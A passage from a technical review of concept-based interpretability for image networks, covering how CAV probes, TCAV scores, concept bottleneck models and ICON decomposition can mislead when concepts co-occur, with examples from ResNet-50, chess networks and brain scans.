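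Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated signals distractors. To test how much distractors matter in real networks, they added a timestamp to skin photographs, extra brightness to hand X-rays, and particular body parts to computer-drawn birds. They could then find each concept's true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, and on all three datasets, the support vector machine separated the images better, while the difference of means pointed closer to the true direction. The support vector machine's direction also depended on the units of the activations. In a toy example, multiplying one activation by 1,000 shrank its weight in proportion, and analysts often skip the rescaling that would correct for this.

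That comparison favours the difference of means in one respect. Its reference is the change in activations when someone adds a concept to an otherwise unchanged image, and the average of such changes is itself a difference of means. In ordinary photographs, cars usually appear with roads, so the difference of means between photographs with and without cars also includes the effect of the road.

The third method uses Broden's label masks. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shrink each mask to 7 by 7 cells and compute what every cell contributes to the probe's score:

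φ(*h*, *w*) = Σ*c* *v*(*c*, *h*, *w*) *z*(*c*, *h*, *w*)

*c* indexes the feature maps, and *h* and *w* are the cell's row and column. They then choose **v** so that σ(φ) is close to 1 in cells that contain the concept and close to 0 elsewhere, using the same logarithmic loss as before but averaged over cells. Relying on roads doesn't reduce such a probe's loss, because a high contribution from a road cell counts as an error.

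Each of the three can also use pooled activations. An unpooled probe has a separate weight for every cell, so it can treat a wheel at the bottom left differently from the same wheel at the bottom right, and it needs examples of both. Pooling forces all 49 cells of a feature map to share one weight α(*c*), and the score becomes

**v** · **z** = Σ*c* α(*c*) *s*(*c*), with *s*(*c*) = Σ*h,w* *z*(*c*, *h*, *w*)

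Summing and averaging give the same direction, since they differ only by a factor of 49. Taking the maximum of each map instead might also make the probe less sensitive to the object's size, though Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues didn't try it.

To see what the probes had picked up, the researchers looked at the photographs that matched each CAV best and the cells that contributed most to its score. For "car", the logistic regression probe responded most strongly to wheels and stretches of road, and its top photographs were street scenes with buildings and greenery. The probe fitted to masks responded most strongly to shiny metal, and its top photographs showed cars much larger in the frame. Neither probe quite captured the concept "car", though shiny metal, unlike road, is part of a car. The difference of means gave pictures the researchers could hardly tell apart from those for logistic regression.

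### Which layer to probe

The analyst also has to choose a layer, and the CAV that results belongs to that layer only. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs for one concept at two layers could ever be equivalent. Let *f* be the part of the network between the layers. Adding a vector **u** at the earlier layer should then have the same effect as adding **w** at the later one, for every possible set of activations **a**:

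*f*(**a** + **u**) = *f*(**a**) + **w**

Differentiating both sides with respect to **a** removes **w** and leaves *f*′(**a** + **u**) = *f*′(**a**), so shifting the activations by **u** must leave the slope of *f* unchanged. Only a linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats with period **u**, meets this condition. Most image networks contain steps that replace negative numbers with zero, and such a step breaks the condition if the activations can take any value.

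Nicolson and colleagues' measurements agreed with the algebra. They nudged ResNet-50's activations along CAVs for "striped" at two layers and compared the results later in the network. The two nudges matched better than random directions would, but not exactly, and even a vector optimised to match left some error. Exact agreement on every image is a very strict standard, though, and they do not find the result surprising. In practice, it matters more whether an analyst who picks another layer would reach a different conclusion.

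Probes for the same concept can be accurate at every layer and still give conflicting results. Nicolson and colleagues found that probes for "striped" were right more than 96% of the time at every layer they tested. Yet the TCAV scores from the last of those layers suggested that stripes count in favour of the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested that stripes make no difference. They also scored 96 pairs of a concept and a class for agreement across eight layers, where 1 means that every layer gives the same sign of influence and 0 means that the layers split evenly. The average was 0.87, but 13 pairs scored below 0.5, which is worse than a split of six layers to two. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes adjacent layers as often inconsistent. These figures show less inconsistency than that, but an analyst who tests a single layer cannot tell whether the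 layers disagree this much for the pair being studied.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers encode different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the CAV for "car", the images for earlier layers were full of boxy shapes, and recognisable pieces of cars appeared only in the images for later layers.

Most analysts probe late layers because accuracy tends to be highest there. This is a reasonable default for objects but a poor one for some other concepts. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained to detect melanoma, probes for dark borders and dark corners, which are traces of how the photograph was taken, lost accuracy in later layers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that the best layer depends on both the concept and the architecture. Even for objects, high accuracy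 doesn't guarantee that a layer is a good choice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved ResNet-50's activations along a "dog" CAV, which should raise the scores of its many dog breeds. It did at most layers, but at several late layers the breeds did not stand out. They attribute this to poor concept alignment rather than a lack of information, because the information a linear probe can read generally increases with depth.

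One proposed remedy is to merge the CAVs from all layers into a single vector. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to do this and reports that it makes the scores more consistent. But if the layers encode different parts of a concept, their disagreement is information about the network, and merging the vectors hides it.

### Concepts that share a direction

A CAV is named after the label on its positive images, and Nicolson and colleagues tested how misleading that name can be. They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which every image shows four shapes of various colours and textures. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were independent, a second on images in which only triangles could be red, and a third on images in which all triangles, and only triangles, were red. The similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" was not positive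 in the first network and was slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

The third result was unavoidable because the probe images came from the same altered world. An image of four red things was also an image of four triangles, so the two probes learned from the same examples. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network had merged the two concepts or only the probe dataset had. Either way, an analyst who saw only the "red" probe's accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong. Concepts also overlap in photographs, though less completely. In ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" most resembled those for bicycle, road and hedge, and Nicolson and colleagues observed that many of their hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path.

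Their melanoma network is a more worrying case, because a change that raised the probes' accuracy made the CAVs harder to interpret. They trained probes for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular streaks. Accuracy was only 50–65% with random skin images as negatives, and rose to 60–75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. But CAVs with opposite meanings now often resembled each other more than any other CAV. The CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because the probes shared negatives. Both probes had to separate lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them, and whether the vessels were regular made little difference. The importance scores still looked sensible, with irregular features counting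 towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. The researchers nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

### Concepts tied to a place in the image

An unpooled CAV has one weight per feature map in every cell, so it can represent "stripes on the right" instead of "stripes". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the CAV's weights in each cell:

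*S*(*h*, *w*) = √( Σ*c* *v*(*c*, *h*, *w*)² )

An uneven map *S* gives some parts of the image more weight than others. Greying out either the middle or the edges of striped pictures before fitting the probe produced maps with large weights only where stripes were still visible.

With ordinary pictures, the map was even only when averaged over 30 CAVs, each fitted with different random negatives. Each single CAV gave more weight to its own arbitrary patches of the image. So an analyst who fits one unpooled probe for stripes will probably get one that weights, say, the upper left more heavily only because of which negatives were drawn. Photographs can also have a real spatial bias. The CAV for dark borders gave most weight to the top of the image, and accuracy improved when Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the probe images.

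Dependence on position can be useful if the analyst creates it on purpose. Nicolson and colleagues used separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right to test a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". They confirmed that the network was sensitive to stripes on the left and found little sign of sensitivity to stripes on the right. Early results with a vision transformer showed a weaker version of the same effect.

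### Probes that have never seen the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the concept itself. They took a standard probe, for instance one for "horse", ran it on photographs without horses, and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. Then they trained a second probe with those 50 photographs as positive examples and ordinary horse-free photographs as negatives, so its training set contained no horses. They tested both probes on the same new photographs, half of which showed a horse.

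Averaged over the 148 concepts, the standard probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained on mistakes 74%. The probes trained on mistakes therefore had about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over guessing. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the standard CAVs for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

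The mistakes suggest what the probes had learned. The "building" probe's false positives tended to show sky, and the "car" probe's showed roads and buildings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also took the standard "car" CAV and subtracted the part it shared with the CAV trained on mistakes. They generated images to match the original and adjusted vectors, and the vegetation and road prominent in the original CAV's images were largely absent from the adjusted CAV's.

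The accuracy result is convincing. A probe can reach 74% without a single example of the concept, so 74% can't show that a probe has found the concept, and 81% is not much more reassuring. The similarity of 0.62 is less convincing because the procedure partly builds it in. The second probe's positive examples are images that the first CAV scored highly, so the second CAV will tend to point the same way whatever the first one represents.

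Not every mistake reflects a troubling spurious correlation. The "dog" probe, for example, wrongly accepted pictures of other animals. Fur and four legs are part of what a dog looks like, though not enough to make one, so a probe that responds to them is closer to the concept than one that responds to lawns. Missing labels might also have helped the second probe. If annotators had overlooked a few horses, a good horse probe would have accepted those photographs, they would have been counted as mistakes, and the second probe would have been trained on some horses after all. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues don't report checking for this. Missing labels would have to be common to explain an average of 74%, but they could matter for objects that annotators easily miss.

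The researchers mapped how much each cell contributed to a probe's score and found that, for several concepts, including "building", the upper corners of the image contributed strongly. They guess that the probe was detecting sky, and so whether the photograph was taken outdoors. But a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, so they suspect that the focus on corners comes from how the network handles edges. Convolutional layers usually pad the image with a border of zeros so that the kernel can cover the margins, and this gives cells near the border a recognisable signature. A corner cell can then carry information about its position as well as its content. Pooled probes relied on the corners much less, but still did sometimes. Accuracy doesn't reveal this reliance because the test photographs also have sky in their corners.

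### Measuring alignment instead of accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement for concept alignment. The first, *hard accuracy*, is a probe's accuracy on test photographs whose backgrounds they have replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. For example, a probe that relied on pasture to detect horses will miss a horse shown in a kitchen.

The second is a segmentation score, the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that falls inside the concept's mask:

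*S* = mean of [ Σ *m* φ⁺ / Σ φ⁺ ]

Both sums run over the cells of an image, *m* is 1 in cells that contain the concept and 0 elsewhere, and φ⁺ is a cell's contribution with negative values set to zero. (They first spread the constant *b* evenly over the cells, so that the contributions add up to the full score.)

The third is robustness to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If Δ**z** is the resulting change in the activations and **v** has length 1, then

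*R* = 1 − mean of |**v** · Δ**z**| / ‖Δ**z**‖

which is 1 when the change has no effect on the probe's score.

They repeated the comparison five times with 50 positive images per concept, so the accuracy for logistic regression differs slightly from the 81% above. The "equal mix" averages the CAVs from logistic regression and from the fit to masks.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new background |
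|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Fit to masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Equal mix | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Fit to masks, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
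| Equal mix, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

Replacing the background removes nearly all of logistic regression's advantage over guessing. The probes fitted to masks have the worst ordinary accuracy but score best on every other measure. Pooling uses a forty-ninth of the weights without reducing accuracy, and it improves the other scores in the table except the segmentation score of the probe fitted to masks, which drops slightly.

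The probe fitted to masks is trained to do exactly what the segmentation score measures, so its lead there is unsurprising, and hard accuracy is the fairer comparison. A probe that spread its contributions evenly over the image would score the share of the image that the concept covers. Without that baseline, it is hard to judge how bad 0.161 is. A high robustness score is informative only for a probe that also detects its concept, because a random direction in 100,352 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997, higher than every probe in the table.

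Hard accuracy may exaggerate the failure as well. A cut-out horse in a kitchen is unlike anything in ResNet-50's training data, so the network may encode it badly regardless of the probe. Some objects cover as little as 1% of the picture, or about half a cell in a 7 by 7 grid, so a new background changes nearly everything the layer receives. But all the probes were tested on the same altered pictures, so their ranking should be more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

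The difference of means ranks last on all three alignment measures, although Pahde and colleagues found it closest to the true direction. The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of concepts.

Pahde and colleagues had mostly planted their concepts in images that were otherwise alike, so averaging removed everything else. In Broden's photographs, averaging keeps whatever usually accompanies the object. More data doesn't fix this. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues added training images, logistic regression and the fit to masks kept improving, but the difference of means did not. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach barely changes the average, but a classifier is trained to label that image correctly too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend the difference of means mainly when there are few images.

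### How far one network and one layer carry the conclusion

All of these figures come from one layer of one network, ResNet-50, and from objects whose outlines people can draw. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also fitted their probes without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. Many directions were possible, and adding the penalty might have changed which one the fitting returned. They also assumed that every concept corresponds to a direction, which may be false for some.

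The choice of layer probably matters most. Near the end of a convolutional network, each cell draws on a large part of the photograph, so even a cell in the middle of a car holds information about the road. Cells in earlier layers draw on a smaller area, so probes there might depend less on background, but they would also be worse at recognising whole objects. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that later layers may give higher accuracy and worse alignment, but they leave the comparison to future work. Textures and colour casts are also untested, because there is no background to swap when the concept fills the picture.

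The general warning doesn't depend on these details, because the logistic regression loss doesn't distinguish a concept from whatever tends to appear with it, in any network. The entangled CAVs in Nicolson and colleagues' much smaller network had the same cause. But the figures of 74% and 55% can't be assumed to hold for a vision transformer or for a probe trained on thousands of carefully varied images.

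### Whether the prediction depends on the right part of the image

Concept bottleneck models allow a related test because they are trained from the start to predict concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of photographs and measured how much each concept's predicted probability changed. If a model predicts the colour of a bird's tail from the tail itself, hiding the tail should change that probability a lot, while hiding other parts should have little effect.

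On bird photographs, hiding the relevant part changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. On everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. The bird model was evidently inferring the tail from the rest of the bird. This inference is often sound, and Raman and colleagues note that training may even require it, since some photographs are labelled with the colour of a tail that is not visible. But a user who reads "white tail" in the explanation will assume that the model detected one in the photograph.

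They also derived a bound on how well a model can do without looking. Suppose that *s* other features each reveal the concept with an error of at most α, and that each is present in at least a share β of images. Then some predictor that ignores the concept itself has an error of at most

ε ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, if they occur independently. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, so a model could be right about 92% of the time without using information from the tail.

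Raman and colleagues trained models on simple drawings of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position carried no information about the shape at another, so there was no shortcut to learn. Their seven-layer model predicted every concept correctly. Hiding the relevant shape changed its prediction by 0.500, while hiding another shape changed it by only 0.052. They then searched for the most damaging change they could make outside the relevant region, and found they could push the prediction from one extreme to the other. Such a search finds patterns that would never occur in a real image, so it reveals little about the model's ordinary behaviour. But it does show that a model can rely on the right region in every normal image and still be open to influence from elsewhere.

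On photographs, masking changed the predictions of newer kinds of bottleneck model less, but with the birds it made almost no difference which part was hidden. One model's predictions changed by 0.008 when the relevant part was hidden and by 0.007 when another part was. On the drawings, two of the newer models did worse than the seven-layer one. Hiding an unrelated shape changed their predictions by 0.355 and 0.329, nearly as much as hiding the relevant shape did. Training data with more varied combinations of concepts seemed to help more. When Raman and colleagues kept a larger share of the combinations in the training set, predictions for images with the same concept label varied less. However, removing combinations also removed images, so some of that improvement may come from having more data.

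## Whether the model uses a concept it encodes

A probe can show that a concept is decodable, but to find out whether the network uses it, an analyst has to connect the concept's direction to the network's output.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues make the connection with a derivative. Let **a** be the activations of one image at the chosen layer, let *h*(**a**) be the score that the later layers compute from them for a class such as "zebra", and let **v** be the CAV for "striped", scaled to length 1. The effect of a tiny step along the CAV is

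*S* = lim [*h*(**a** + ε**v**) − *h*(**a**)] / ε = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

as ε shrinks to zero. The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation, so *S* is positive when a small step towards "striped" makes the network favour "zebra". The TCAV score is then

TCAV = (number of zebra images with *S* > 0) / (number of zebra images)

Only the sign of *S* counts. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use its size instead.

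Almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has some effect on the class score, so even a meaningless CAV gets a TCAV score. To filter out such CAVs, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random negative images each time. They discard the concept if a t-test does not show that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test removed a misleadingly high score for the concept "dotted" in the zebra class.

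They also tested TCAV scores in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets in which the captions matched the pictures at different rates. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relies on captions should do badly. In this test, the networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while the cue they used for cucumbers varied by network. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. When fifty people were shown heatmaps of important pixels instead, they picked the more important of the two cues 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

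The result is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect. Kim and colleagues made the caption CAVs by shuffling every pixel outside the caption, and analysts can rarely separate an object from its surroundings so cleanly.

### When the score can only be 0 or 1

In ResNet-50, each class score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages in the last layer, plus a constant: *h*(**a**) = **w** · **a** + *b*. The gradient of this function is **w**, whatever the image, so

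*S* = **w** · **v**

for every image. Either all the zebra images count towards the TCAV score or none do, and the score is 1 or 0.

For a layer with two activations, class weights (2, −1) and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the TCAV score is 1. If the weights were a hundred times smaller, *S* would be 0.004 and the score would still be 1. With the original weights, turning the CAV by 13 degrees, to about (0.40, 0.92), makes *S* about −0.12 and the score 0. A small error in the CAV can therefore change the score from 1 to 0, even though the effect is close to zero in both cases.

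The same is true of the 7 by 7 maps just before the averaging, since averaging is also linear. (It is not true of the class's probability, which depends on the other classes' scores too, so its derivative can change sign between images.)

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) observed in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that scores also drift towards the extremes in the layers leading up to the output. They attribute this to the remaining computation becoming more nearly linear. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a concept matters more in later layers. For example, Kim and colleagues describe the score of a racial concept for the class "ping-pong ball" as a stronger signal nearer the output, but some of that rise may be due to this increasing linearity.

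A concept can pass the significance test even when the sign of its apparent influence varies between refits of the CAV. Suppose an analyst refits the CAV 500 times at the last layer and gets a score of 1 in 280 cases and 0 in the other 220. The average is 0.56 and the *t* statistic is about 2.7, so the concept passes, even though its apparent influence had the opposite sign in 44% of the refits.

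Pfau and colleagues tested how often the t-test accepts concepts that ought to be irrelevant. They chose two unlikely pairs, colour for the class "apron" and texture for the class "great white shark", and every test they ran on GoogLeNet came out significant. Their alternative is to shuffle the labels of the concept images, fit CAVs to the shuffled labels, and ask how often these score at least as far from the midpoint as the real CAV. They also replace the derivative with a step of a definite size α and measure the change in the class's probability *p*:

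*s* = *p*(**a** + α**v**) − *p*(**a**)

Together, the two changes reduced the false positives to 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and to none after a correction for multiple tests. With the shuffling test alone, 60% of the shark results were still significant. Nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the significant shark results may not be errors. Shuffling also can't help with class scores at a linear last layer, because every shuffled CAV scores 0 or 1 there too, so the real CAV's score can never be unusual.

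The finite step also gave better results than the derivative for individual images. Pfau and colleagues trained a network to find cancer in pictures of lymph tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous examples. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and measured how much each prediction moved. At one early layer, the finite step correctly ranked pairs of images by sensitivity 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the derivative. At three later layers, the finite step was correct 83–91% of the time and the derivative 68–70%.

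### Changing the activations and watching the output

A finite step along a CAV is an *intervention*: the analyst changes the activations, runs the rest of the network and compares the outputs. Adding a multiple of the CAV should make the network behave as if the image showed more of the concept. To remove the concept instead, the analyst subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the CAV:

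**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**) **v**

For the CAV (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (3, 1) has **a** · **v** = 2.6, and removing the component along the CAV leaves (1.44, −1.08). With class weights (2, −1), the image's score falls from 5 to 3.96. This drop of 1.04 is the amount removed (2.6) times the sensitivity (0.4), so it reflects the size of the effect on this image, which the TCAV score does not.

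A probe reads the activations but doesn't test whether the model's output depends on them. An intervention tests this by changing the activations along the probe's direction. If the output changes, it depends on something encoded along that direction, though not necessarily the concept.

Removing a CAV's direction can remove information about other concepts too, so a change in the model's output may not show that it uses the concept the CAV is named for. For example, if a CAV for "car" partly points towards roads, removing it also removes some information about roads. *ICON decomposition* gives an example from photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The CAVs for the two were nearly the same, and pushing an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair.

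The worked example shows another problem. Removal produced an average of −1.08, but the averages in ResNet-50's last layer are never negative, because an earlier step replaces negative numbers with zero. No photograph could have produced that value, so the network's response may reveal more about how it handles impossible inputs than about stripes.

Removal can also be incomplete. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, describe an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could find about a property at one layer of a language model. Later layers could still recover part of it, presumably from traces that a linear probe can't detect. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept, since the network may be using information that wasn't removed.

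### Probe accuracy and playing strength in chess

Pálsson and Björnsson trained networks on data without the concept, rather than editing activations. They studied Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluates positions with a small neural network. Chess has the advantage that game results reflect a concept's value.

For each of six concepts, every chess position with that concept was deleted from the training data and a new network was trained on the rest. Each new network then played 9,000 games against the normal one, and its loss in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, served as the concept's importance. Removing positions where only one side had a queen led to a loss of 31.6 points. The loss was 21.7 points for a pair of bishops on one side only, 11.7 for a pair of rooks, 10.0 for a pair of knights and 6.7 for bishops on opposite colours. The sixth concept, having exactly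 five pawns on dark squares, was deliberately chosen to be irrelevant to play, and its loss of 1.8 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

Probes on the normal network were nearly as accurate for the bishop pair as for the knight pair, although losing the bishop pair did about twice as much harm as losing the knight pair. Across all six concepts, linear probe accuracy correlated with importance at 0.69. With only six points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the comparison between bishops and knights is better evidence than the correlation.

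Pálsson and Björnsson got better results by measuring how far a probe's accuracy fell between the normal network and the one trained without the concept. This drop had a correlation with importance of 0.83 for a linear probe and 0.92 for a small neural network used as a probe. Comparing the normal network with an untrained one, a common recommendation, didn't help.

Elo loss is an imperfect measure of importance, as the researchers acknowledge, because deleting positions also deletes whatever else tends to occur in them, and it shrank the training set by up to 14%. Retraining also tests whether a concept is useful to learn, which is slightly different from whether one finished network uses it. The program trained without knight pairs, for example, overvalued the second knight.

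A network can use information even as a linear probe gets worse at detecting it. In one experiment, a network learned to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, yet the rebuilt position showed the queen correctly. The 32 numbers must have contained that information, because the second half of the network had no other input.

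### Changing the score without touching the model

A TCAV score is meant to describe a network, but it can change while the network stays the same, because it also depends on the images that define the concept. Brown and Kvinge (2023) show in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that subtle changes to those images alone can make "scaly" look unimportant for recognising snakes, or corgis look important for recognising honeycombs. The altered images often had the same effect with networks other than the one they were designed for, and they also disrupted a second method that relies on CAVs.

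Few analysts face deliberate sabotage, though a company that supplies both a model and the concept images for auditing it would have a motive. For other analysts, it matters more that ordinary random noise in the concept images also shifted the scores. Brown and Kvinge suspect that natural differences between the concept images and the network's training images could have the same effect.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

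Probing for one concept at a time can't distinguish that concept from others that tend to occur with it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) proposes considering all the concepts together and measuring how much of the variation in the activations each one explains, rather than how well the activations predict each concept.

The method first applies *partial least squares* to the activations of a few hundred images at one layer and a table of the images' labels, including the class. This step finds a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of labels that vary together as strongly as possible across the images. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and finds the next pair, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% to the covariation explained.

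Each weighted sum of activations carries a known part of the layer's variance, and a regression shows how much of that part the labels can predict. The method then splits the predictable part between the labels by adding them to the regression one at a time. The label with the largest weight in the pair goes first, and each later one gets credit only for what it explains beyond those already included. Adding up a label's credit over all pairs gives its share of the layer's variance, and

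(sum of the labels' shares) + (unexplained share) = 1

The shares therefore have the same meaning at every layer, which probe accuracies and TCAV scores do not.

The researchers tested the method against known answers using a simulator that draws simple shapes. They could label each picture with 100 concepts, of which only 15 influenced what it showed. Most of the others were correlated with one of the 15. They defined a concept's true importance at a layer as the share of variance produced by changing that concept in the simulator. They trained 90 networks and scored each method's error from 0 (a perfect match with the true shares) to 1 (complete disagreement).

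In the two hidden layers examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, an older regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). Most of ICON's gain came from being less affected by irrelevant concepts that correlate with relevant ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant concept grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by at most 1.2 with ICON.

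As the paper acknowledges, this comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true answers were shares of variance, which ICON estimates directly and probes don't. This advantage matters less for the growth factors, which compare each method with itself.

### An artifact the model never learned

The skin-lesion experiment uses real photographs. To create a shortcut, the researchers pasted the outline of a microscope lens onto between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the dataset. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more the network's accuracy depended on it, by up to 7 percentage points. The share of total importance, across all concepts and classes, that ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

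The more revealing test used the clean network, which was trained without any images of the lens. Without changing the network, the researchers audited it with sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the network's last two layers, ICON always attributed less than 1% of the total importance to the lens. The linear probe attributed more to it as the correlation rose, up to 12%. The probe was partly measuring the link between the lens and melanoma in the audit images, so an analyst who trusted it would have concluded that the network used a shortcut it could not have learned.

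An audit of a network that did rely on the lens could still wrongly find that it used another concept. The researchers added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to some of the images with a lens. ICON again gave the timestamp under 1%. A TCAV score based on the difference of means gave it about 9%, and one based on the usual linear probe ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets.

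Comparing layers also helped, because an analyst who looked only at an early layer could not have told the clean network from one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas. Both networks encoded the lens in their early layers, since it was in the pixels. The encoding faded before the output in the clean network but remained in the other.

### Giving shared variance to the strongest concept

When two concepts usually occur together, much of the variance they explain could be attributed to either. ICON attributes all of this shared variance to the concept with the larger weight. The paper presents this as a convention chosen to avoid false alarms, but it can understate the other concept's contribution.

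Suppose that a scanner setting *c*₁ and a patient's sex *c*₂ both really influence an activation, that each has a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8:

*h* = 3*c*₁ + 2*c*₂

The variance of *h* is 9 + 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 6 = 22.6. The scanner setting has the higher covariance with *h* (4.6 against 4.4), so it goes first and gets 4.6² = 21.16, or 94% of the total. Sex gets the remaining 1.44, or 6%, although its effect is two thirds as strong as the scanner setting's. Because the covariances are so close, chance variation in the sample could reverse the order, and then sex would get 86% and the scanner setting 14%.

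Other conventions have the same problem, because the labels and activations don't determine which split is right. Counting only the variance that each concept explains alone would assign 3.24 to the scanner setting and 1.44 to sex, and most of the variance to neither. Averaging over the possible orders would split the shared part between them, but would also assign variance to a companion that had no effect.

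The simulation could not expose this weakness, because whenever two of its concepts were correlated, at most one of them influenced the picture. The skin-lesion audits leave a similar gap. The researchers showed that ICON detects real reliance on the lens when the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit images is 0.30. At a correlation of 0.94, they showed that it correctly finds no reliance in a network that ignores the lens, but not that it would detect reliance in a network that uses it. At that correlation, only about 12% of the variance in the lens label is independent of the melanoma label (1 − 0.94²). If the melanoma label were considered first, the lens label could explain little more. An analyst should therefore audit with images in which the suspected shortcut and the class often occur without each other.

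In one brain-scan example, a stronger cause may have outweighed a weaker one. A network trained to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON traced its output mainly to sex, and once sex was accounted for, drinking explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also flagged several health measures, which left the explanation unclear. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%.

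That supports ICON's main finding, since two thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared, but it doesn't show that sex explained all of the first network's advantage. With about 1,200 test participants, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.4 points. The remaining 3.3 points are more than twice that, so they could reflect a faint sign of drinking in the brain that the first network also used. Or the second network may have found that sign only because it could no longer rely on sex.

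### The share that no concept explains

Another network predicted people's age from their brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope that the gap between predicted and actual age can reveal disease, so they want to be sure that scanner settings or income don't drive the gap. According to ICON, actual age explained about 77% of the variance in the predictions, and the other 30 concepts together explained at most about 1%. The linear probe ranked employment status second, after age, and sex third.

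The researchers took the five concepts that each method ranked highest, eight in all, and checked them in two other ways. First, they assembled test groups in which a concept had no link to age. They could do this for six of the concepts, and the network's error did not change significantly in any of these groups. (They couldn't do it for employment status, partly because nobody in the youngest group had retired.) Second, they tested statistically whether predictions still varied with a concept when age and the other seven concepts were held fixed. They detected small effects only for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age. Neither check supported the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly.

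Age accounted for 77% of the variance in predictions, the other listed concepts for about 1%, and the remaining 22% was not attributed to any concept. That unattributed variance is a large part of what an audit of the age gap needs to explain. ICON makes several suspected causes look unlikely, but it does not identify what moves the predictions away from a person's real age.

In the skin-lesion networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it fell to 55% in the clean network and 42% in the one trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas. *ICON decomposition* gives two possible reasons for a large unexplained share. A concept may be missing from the list, or the network may encode a listed concept in a form that no weighted sum can capture, and the method can't yet distinguish between these cases.

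A concept that accounts for a large share of the variance in a hidden layer is not necessarily cause for alarm. Later layers may ignore much of that variance, while a direction with little variance can determine the prediction. Variance in the activations corresponds directly to variance in the network's predictions only at the output. The paper therefore recommends following concepts across several layers and confirming any suspicion with a targeted test.

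### Failures to perceive and failures to use

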